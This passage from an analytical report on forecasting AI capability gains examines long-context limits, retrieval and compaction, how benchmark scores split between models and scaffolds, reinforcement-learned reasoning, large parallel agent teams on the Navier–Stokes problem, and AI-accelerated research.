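where s* measures how well the evidence matches what the model needs at that moment, and each s_j measures the same for one of the other tokens. Suppose the evidence has a score of 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens have scores of 0. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the evidence keeps about 96% of the attention. If one more token has a score of 10, that share drops to about 49%. A single close rival therefore does far more harm than a thousand irrelevant tokens.

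Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion weights was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences, some giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person who read several codes for the same river would also have to guess.

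Liu's objection to the masking experiment is stronger. Masking the neutral filler lowered the model's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no harm when visible. Masking leaves long gaps of a kind that don't occur in training, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of length alone. But length may still matter for reasoning. In one of Liu's own tests, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36%.

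These experiments mostly used small or old models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, padded a set of visual puzzles with other puzzles and ran each test ten times. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Differences this small could be due to chance. Because the shortest input was about 99,000 tokens, the experiment doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy. The padding's content mattered much more than its length. When 400 padding puzzles came with their solutions, GPT-5.5 scored 61%, even though the input was two and a half times as long as it was without the solutions.

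Models with the same advertised window can also differ widely in how well they handle long inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both accept about 1.05 million tokens, but on a retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%, according to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı* (Küstür, 2026). Among 26 models that answered questions about documents in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, but one model lost nothing.

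### Ways around a short window

A model can search the material and read only the passages it needs, a method called *retrieval*. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and gave the model ordinary search commands. In one task, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched the grammar for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around a match.

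GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on all seven long-input benchmarks when it searched the input than when the whole input was in its window. On BABILong, which hides short facts in book-length text, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 94%, although the model never had more than 16,000 tokens in its window. On LongBench v2, which has more realistic documents, accuracy rose only from 70.8% to 72.6%. The searching model could also run commands and work in several steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length.

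Agents that work for a long time fill their context windows with their own history. A common remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Belcak and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by between −3.3 and +4.4 points. A weaker model, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fixed 53% of a set of software bugs with its full history but only 3.6% under the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room left to make progress. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing the context made agents decline faster as tasks got longer.

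A summary also has to leave something out. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later needs the result of one particular toss. No short summary will reliably contain that result, but the agent could look it up if the scaffold had saved a full record.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab propose that the model call itself on parts of the input. The scaffold stores the input in a programming environment and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes a program that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to another copy of the model or to a smaller model, and combines the answers. If the task is to compare pairs of entries, for instance, the copies can classify each entry and ordinary code can compare the results. The researchers tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini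 for the pieces.

| Method, with GPT-5 | Questions about program code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Classifying and combining lines (131,000) | Comparing pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with a search engine | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
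| Model calls itself on parts | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Search helped a lot when the answer was in a few of the thousand documents, but not when nearly every line mattered. Summaries failed completely on the pairs, but a cheaper model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them, and a better one might have kept more information. The recursive method was best on all four tasks. It cost an average of 33 cents per question on the pairs, compared with 16 cents for giving GPT-5 the whole input.

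### What a new input or a longer window predicts

A simple way to describe both dimensions is

P = g × q,

where P is performance on a task, g is 1 if the system can take in what the task requires and 0 if it can't, and q is how well it then does the task. When a developer announces a new input or a longer window, g changes from 0 to 1 for some tasks. The announcement says little about q.

People could foresee that models would operate computers by looking at the screen. OSWorld set tasks of this kind, with scripts to check them, when the best model could complete only about 12% of them. But nobody could have predicted from the fact that models accepted screenshots whether they would overtake people in two years or in ten. The later rise to 90% was almost entirely a change in q.

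Even g is hard to determine from a model's specifications. GPT-5's context window is far too short for 11 million tokens, but with the recursive method and the same window, it answered 91.3% of the questions about a thousand documents. A forecaster who treated the window as a limit and didn't consider the scaffold would have missed this jump. Similarly, someone who assumed that office work requires seeing the screen would have underestimated a text-only model with code tools.

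Sometimes a dimension that looks helpful makes a system perform worse. One example is *external memory*, a store of notes that an agent keeps outside its context window from one task to the next. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that the designers of several such systems assumed that updating the notes would at worst do no harm. They tested this by giving GPT-5.4 correct solutions to puzzles it could already solve and having it turn them into general lessons, which it revised as more solutions arrived. On 19 puzzles that it had solved perfectly without notes, its accuracy fell to 54%.

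Some of that fall may come from picking puzzles that the model had happened to get right. On a wider set of 33, its average still fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. Stronger models also declined after an initial gain, even when they could manage the notes as they liked. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then ended at 68%.

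Repeated rewriting caused the problem by dropping details and turning narrow lessons into false general rules. When GPT-5.4 kept the original solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles was 76.6%, compared with 38.6% with no memory. "Has external memory" would therefore be a poor entry in a list of dimensions, because it covers both a method that nearly doubled accuracy and one that can make an agent perform worse than before.

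## Tools and scaffolds: how much of an agent's ability belongs to the model

A scaffold that let GPT-5 work through documents in parts allowed it to handle far more of them than fit in its context window, with no change to the model. To trace a jump in ability to its causes, an analyst has to know how much of an agent's performance comes from the model, how much comes from the scaffold, and whether the two contributions simply add together.

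### From prompt to tool call to result

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold first assembles a prompt with the bug report, general instructions and a description of each tool, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the program's tests. The model can only output text, so to open a file it writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the file to open. The scaffold reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then receives the longer prompt and writes its next request.

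If the model misspells a tool's name, the scaffold may return an error message so that the model can try again. If the model's repair fails the tests, the scaffold adds the test output to the prompt, and the model can try another. The cycle ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe this loop with three procedures. In slightly simplified form, each round is

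c = C(s), a ∼ π(c), s′ = U(s, a).

Here s is the current state, which includes the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. Procedure C selects what goes into the model's context, c. The model, π, produces an action, a, and ∼ means that its output is partly random. Procedure U carries out the action and updates the state to s′. Procedure T determines when to stop. Everything except π is the scaffold, which many engineers call a *harness*.

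Scaffolds range from very simple to elaborate. ReAct, a common one, repeats a cycle of action and result. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model proposes a strategy before every step, several copies suggest actions, and several more rate the suggestions. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists many other things a scaffold may contain, including memory, compaction, written guides for particular jobs and voting among several answers. Some of these are separate dimensions, so the word "scaffold" covers several dimensions at once. A study that compares whole scaffolds can't show which part made the difference.

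Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with three parts that they could switch off one at a time. They tested it with two open models on 107 medical tasks, including browser work such as resolving an insurance denial. With the full scaffold, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44% of the browser tasks. When they switched off the summaries of older history, the model's context overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts and its success rate fell by 39 points.

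Another switch removed a running plan that the scaffold displayed at every step. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop much earlier on the browser tasks, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen's success rate on the same tasks didn't change, so how much a plan helps depends on the model.

### A model term, a scaffold term and a term for the pair

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, built this dependence into an equation. The data were the public results of 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Bulut used a form of item response theory in which an agent's ability has three parts:

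ln(P / (1 − P)) = μ + γ + δ − b.

P is the agent's chance of solving a task and b is the task's difficulty. The model contributes μ, the scaffold contributes γ, and their particular pairing contributes δ. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in *logits*. The simplest item response formula uses the same unit for ability, so an agent one logit above a task's difficulty again has a 73% chance of solving it.

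If δ were always zero, a good scaffold would raise every model's ability by the same number of logits. The pair term δ allows for an *interaction*, meaning that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. In Bulut's data, for example, an agent from the software company EPAM solved 53% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's best result among the scaffolds that Bulut could compare directly. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent solved only 26%, while two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, solved 38% to 39%. No single value of γ can describe EPAM's agent, because γ would have to be high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and low for GPT-4o.

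To compare the three parts, Bulut estimated how widely each varies across the leaderboard. The variances were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for pairs. The model's share is therefore

1.66 / (1.66 + 1.19 + 0.29) = 53%,

and the same calculation gives 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pair.

A share of 9% may sound negligible, but variances are squares and make small effects look smaller than they are. The standard deviation of the pair term is √0.29, or 0.54 logits, which is about 42% of the standard deviation for models. Take an agent that would have a 50% chance at some task if only its model and scaffold mattered. If its pair term is one standard deviation above average, the chance becomes

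1 / (1 + e^−0.54) = 63%,

and if it is one below, the chance becomes 37%. At a task where the agent would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, the same changes give 94% and 84%. An agent's score on a whole benchmark usually moves less than 13 points, because many tasks are so easy or so hard for it that half a logit hardly matters.

The 38% for scaffolds is much less trustworthy. Separating a model's contribution from a scaffold's requires testing the model in several scaffolds and the scaffold with several models, which statisticians call a *crossed* design. On this leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company enters one model in one scaffold of its own and gets a high score, either could be responsible, and how the credit is divided between them depends mostly on the assumptions of the statistical method.

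Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the scaffold's fell to 14% and the pair's to 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the uncertainty ranges are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. In this subset, the evidence for a pair effect was strong, but the evidence for a scaffold effect common to all models was not statistically significant.

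Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, gives firmer estimates because far more of its models and scaffolds overlap. Across 143 runs, the model's share was 88% (between 82% and 93%), and the other two shares were 8% and 4%.

Besides true interaction, the pair term captures everything that differs between two runs but doesn't appear in their labels, including chance. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from different dates. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, a spread of 23 percentage points between runs with the same name. Faulty data can have an even larger effect. Bulut removed two runs whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. Keeping them would have raised the variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67.

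Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running the experiment themselves. They tested five open models in each of five scaffolds and ran every combination three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. The repeated runs let them separate interactions between models and scaffolds from chance.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut: SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | Included in the pair |
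| Bulut: SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | Included in the pair |
| Bulut: Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% | Included in the pair |
| Wang and colleagues: medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The medical figures are averages over four kinds of task, and the results varied widely between them. When the agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and the pair together accounted for 40% of the variation.

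The scaffold often affected whether the agent answered. The share of attempts that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds on the two kinds of task that required one. On questions that agents answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A better scaffold can therefore produce a large jump in a benchmark score mainly by getting a model to finish and submit work it could already do.

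### Why other studies reach different answers

Gundlach and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Bulut. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. They first fitted a formula that predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and it explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold to the formula improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

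They also found that changing the scaffold sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold reduced cost as much as roughly two years of progress in models.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from holding price fixed. Suppose a large model solves 70% of tasks at a dollar each and a small one solves 50% at ten cents each. If spending ten times as much usually adds 20 points, the formula attributes the whole gap to price and none of it to the model. The formula still rates a wasteful scaffold as worse, because the scaffold raises the cost without raising accuracy. But Bulut's equation gives two scaffolds that solve the same tasks the same γ, even if one costs a hundred times as much to run.

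*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check, because it analyses results from the same leaderboard without adjusting for price. It found that neither models nor scaffolds clearly mattered more, which suggests that price explains only part of the result. The leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, often a general one and one written for that benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the general scaffold they used as the baseline. A worse baseline would have made every other scaffold look better.

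In February 2026, METR tested whether specialised scaffolds would raise its time horizon estimates. Sceptics had suggested that the estimates were too low because METR used general-purpose scaffolds, while companies had put great effort into specialised ones for programming. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in plain ReAct, a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe, another general-purpose scaffold. To see how far the results depended on the choice of tasks, it repeated the comparisons on many random redraws of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

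The token budgets were large, at 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5, so METR's test would hardly show the benefit of a scaffold whose main advantage is using fewer tokens. The tasks also didn't let the specialised scaffolds use some of their strengths. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

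On other tasks, even well-made scaffolds can produce very different scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

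The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts affected by a software fault. If those count as wrong answers, the largest gap between its scaffolds is 14 points. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so part of its deficit may come from its tools rather than the structure of its loop.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for the smallest Claude model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that weaker models were more sensitive to their scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* (2026). A forecaster can't safely assume that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve, since a strong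 model may have more ability for a good scaffold to bring out.

The shares credited to the model and the scaffold also depend on which models and scaffolds a researcher compares. If all the cars in a race are identical, differences in lap time come entirely from the drivers, even though the cars still affect how fast everyone goes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks. They attributed 41.4% of the explained variation to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold. But they compared just two scaffolds, ReAct and a similar loop with a stricter format for tool calls, while their models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

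*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the model's share of the variation in results can change with the scaffold. Its agents had to download trade records from a simulated service that produced errors and duplicates. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed downloads, removed duplicates, went through all the pages and submitted the result. Seven models submitted identical data, so the model's share of the variation was zero. A script with no language model did almost as well on the benchmark as the leading agents.

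The researchers then left all of those decisions to the models and compared the submissions with the true records. On one task, four of the seven models got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero. The models and the job were the same in both tests. We can therefore say how much of an agent's ability belongs to the model only for a particular set of models, scaffolds and tasks, and a particular way of scoring them.

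### When the order reverses

For someone choosing a model, the interaction between model and scaffold matters most when it changes which option is best. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of scaffolds across pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified. In six of the nine comparisons the data allowed, the gap between the scaffolds differed between the two models by more than chance could easily explain. In two of them, both involving EPAM's agent, the scaffolds' ranking reversed. These are public submissions, so the scaffold's version or the team's effort could account for some of the differences.

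*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can also reverse models' rankings within a benchmark. On the GAIA questions in their data, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a chance of about 58% that two models keep their order when the scaffold changes, where 50% would mean the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. Bulut found more stable rankings. Among pairs of models that ran in the same two scaffolds, the order reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap between the models was small in both.

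More test questions don't necessarily settle which model is better. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models apart from their scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability approaches

V / (V + W/n),

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance of the interaction and n is the number of scaffolds. If W is as large as V and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1 / (1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks it has. On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the reliability for complete agents was at least 0.935. For models alone it was between 0.148 and 0.841, and more tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10.

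### Predicting a combination nobody has tried

If model and scaffold abilities are additive, an analyst can predict how well an untested combination will perform. Suppose a model is 1 logit better than average and a scaffold is 0.5 better. On a task where an average agent would succeed half the time, their predicted total is 1.5 logits, or a success rate of 82%. The pair term, which is the effect specific to that combination, is unknown until the combination has been run. If it is within one standard deviation of zero (0.54 logits, using Bulut's figure), the true success rate is between 72% and 88%.

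Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested a version of this method with no pair term. They withheld the results of some combinations and predicted which tasks those agents would solve. For a randomly chosen success and failure on SWE-bench Verified, the method rated the success as more likely 93% of the time. Using only the number of other agents that solved each task gives 85%, and a method given the withheld results reaches 95%.

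These numbers support adding the two abilities less strongly than they appear to. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with the larger of the two, and then with the smaller. In a related test on SWE-bench Verified, the sum reached 93.9% and both alternatives reached 93.7%, so the data hardly distinguish between the three rules. The rules have very different consequences for a future jump, however. If abilities add, a better scaffold helps every model. If only the smaller one counts, a better scaffold does nothing for an agent whose model is weaker than its scaffold, and a new model could suddenly make an existing scaffold valuable.

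Liu and colleagues report an even closer fit for an additive formula, which accounted for 98.9% of the variation across 20 model-scaffold combinations. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers, so it would fit 20 results closely even if the abilities did not add.

Bulut's test is more informative because it measures errors in predicting the agents' actual scores. For 36 withheld SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold each appeared in other runs, but never together, the average error was 7.4 percentage points. Guessing the average of all runs gave an error of 19.3 points. But using the same model's average score in other scaffolds gave an error of 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold didn't improve the prediction. On Terminal-Bench, scaffold information helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

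An error of 7 points is small compared with the full range of scores on SWE-bench Verified, from less than 1% to 79%. But Liu and colleagues found that only 8.8 points separated the top thirty entries, so we couldn't reliably use a prediction this rough to distinguish a leading agent from one well down the list.

Predictions for untested combinations of model and scaffold get worse as the interaction between the two grows. Bulut simulated leaderboards in which the standard deviation between models was 1 logit. The average error for untested combinations was about 5 points when the standard deviation of the interaction was 0.3, and 14 to 15 points when it was 1. In the latter case, adding more tasks hardly reduced the error. Real leaderboards may also make combinations look more predictable than they are, because teams choose their own pairings and are unlikely to submit one that works badly.

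Training a model inside the scaffold it will use could increase the interaction. Ge and colleagues warn that abilities may stop being additive as this becomes more common. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such training may already help Claude models in Claude Code, although they can't establish this from their data, and METR saw no such advantage for Opus 4.5. *Finding the Right Fit* describes experiments in which the same model received further training in different scaffolds. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which its developer makes, and 22.6 in Codex, likely because it already suited Qwen Code and had much more to learn about Codex.

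Simple format mismatches can also spoil a prediction. In one version of Wang and colleagues' scaffold, the model had to search for tools and then call them through a special command. Qwen found the tools but kept calling them by name, and the scaffold rejected those calls in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Qwen used three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

Other parts of a scaffold do nothing until a task reaches a certain size. In the commercial and open-source scaffolds that Wang and colleagues tested, compaction started in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so those runs would give little reason to think it important. In their own scaffold, which had a tighter context limit, removing compaction caused the 39-point fall on browser tasks. An analyst who measured its contribution on short tasks and applied the result to long ones would have missed nearly all of that effect.

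The method fails most clearly when a component is new. When the earlier data included the model or the scaffold but not both, Bulut's average error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks. When the data included neither, the method could only predict an average agent, and it was off by 19.6 points on Terminal-Bench. It assumes every unknown model or scaffold makes an average contribution, so it cannot forecast that a new one will be unusually good.

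Once the new agent exists, a short test gives a much better estimate of its score than a prediction does. Bulut simulated a test that picks each task based on the agent's earlier results, as some computerised school exams do. After 25 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, the estimated score was within 3.2 points of the full result on average.

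## New causes of improvement: trained reasoning, many agents, and AI doing AI research

The method for predicting agents' scores did worst when the model or the scaffold was new. A list of causes has a similar weakness, because it can only include causes known when it was written. Davidson and colleagues published their five types of technique in 2023, and Aschenbrenner his three sources of progress in 2024. Since then, three other causes have grown large: training models to reason, running thousands of agents at once, and having AI do AI research.

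### How a model learns to reason

A *reasoning model* works through a problem at length before it answers. It acquires this skill through *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic procedure rewards successful attempts. Developers give the model a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts and writes out its steps each time. A checker then gives each attempt a reward r, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a common version of the method, the procedure adjusts the model's weights in proportion to

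A = r − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem. A positive A makes the model more likely to write those steps again, and a negative A makes it less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Nobody has to write out a good solution or point to the step that went wrong. Over many problems, the habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common, such as checking a calculation or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

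If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, A is 0 for each attempt, and the model learns nothing from them. The technique therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. The same reinforcement learning might greatly improve one model but do nothing for a slightly weaker one.

The trained model also writes out more reasoning before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so a 10,000-token solution involves about a hundred times as much calculation as a 100-token one. The model can also build on results it has already written down. People had used step-by-step prompts to get these benefits for years, but reinforcement learning trains a model to use the extra length well.

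### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, where models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit the past, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

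On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best overall:

y = a₁ + b₁t for models without trained reasoning,

y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models,

where y is the score and t is time. The second line started higher, which is a one-off jump, and its slope b₂ was roughly two to three times b₁. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. Nor can the analysis isolate reinforcement learning. Within the same few months, developers also increased inference compute, and their models began to write out long chains of reasoning.

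Time horizons listed by the newsletter Understanding AI illustrate the change. GPT-4, from March 2023, could do tasks that took a programmer 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The first, slower period includes any jump from o1 itself.

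On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. Computers can easily score WeirdML too, however, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain why it showed no acceleration.

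### How much of this was on the lists

Earlier lists of causes already included the main ingredients of trained reasoning. The 2023 survey's examples included step-by-step prompts and a model that trained on its own working solutions to coding puzzles, which is close to a single round of reinforcement learning with a checker. Aschenbrenner put step-by-step reasoning and further training under "unhobbling" and suggested an exchange rate between longer thinking and training compute. A careful reader in 2024 could have named this kind of improvement, although the lists mostly treated longer thinking and extra training as separate items, when in practice the training was what made the longer thinking so useful.

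The lists helped much less with the size of the effect. The survey's figure for the coding-puzzle technique came from one programming test and very little extra training, and Aschenbrenner had no figure for unhobbling.

One-time gains from a list of techniques also don't explain a steeper trend. If a technique adds a fixed amount to a model's score, the trend line moves up once and then continues at its old slope. For the slope to rise, developers have to keep increasing something year after year. They could do this with reinforcement learning because it initially used a small share of their compute. If that share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% after two years. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget.

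For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In November 2026, METR published a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), so the slowdown doesn't seem to have arrived by then.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

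In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff began on 1 September with an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They divided agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

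One team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

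If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century for one agent. The Euler solution took roughly 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months for one agent. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

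The number of agents may not be the only cause of the result, because several other things changed at the same time. The model was new, and staff replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. The agents started with the Euler solution and received ideas from other groups. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which made the attempt look more promising.

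Some of the credit also belongs to mathematicians. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed "forcing", the approach the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on these equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI heard of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the two released it. OpenAI doesn't describe running the same model on Navier–Stokes with fewer agents, so it's unclear whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

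### What another agent adds

The value of extra agents depends on how they work together. In the simplest arrangement, n agents attack the same problem independently, each with a chance p of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 100 agents and 63% with 1,000, and success is almost certain with 10,000. To an outsider, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, although the only change was that someone spent more on running agents.

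This calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is relatively easy for a proof in Lean but hard for a business plan. The second is that the attempts are independent, whereas copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. If the model can't come up with a crucial idea at all, p is zero and no number of copies will help. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, which presumably made their mistakes less alike.

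Agents can also divide the work, but then the steps that have to happen in order limit the gain. Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, gives the increase in speed as

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n),

where s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence. If s is only 1%, 100 agents work about 50 times as fast as one, and 10,000 work about 99 times as fast. Adding 9,900 agents merely doubles the speed.

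Coordination also becomes harder as groups grow. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 10,000 has almost 50 million. During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 18 pairs in a group of 10,000. Large groups therefore need a way to condense what their members have learned, as Codex did for OpenAI.

The 2023 survey's list also covered parallel agents, at least in principle, under scaffolding and solution selection. But none of its examples used more than 200 times the usual compute per answer, and nobody could safely have extrapolated from that to 10,000 agents exchanging ideas for days.

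### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. The best evidence comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take many of the report's reasons on trust.

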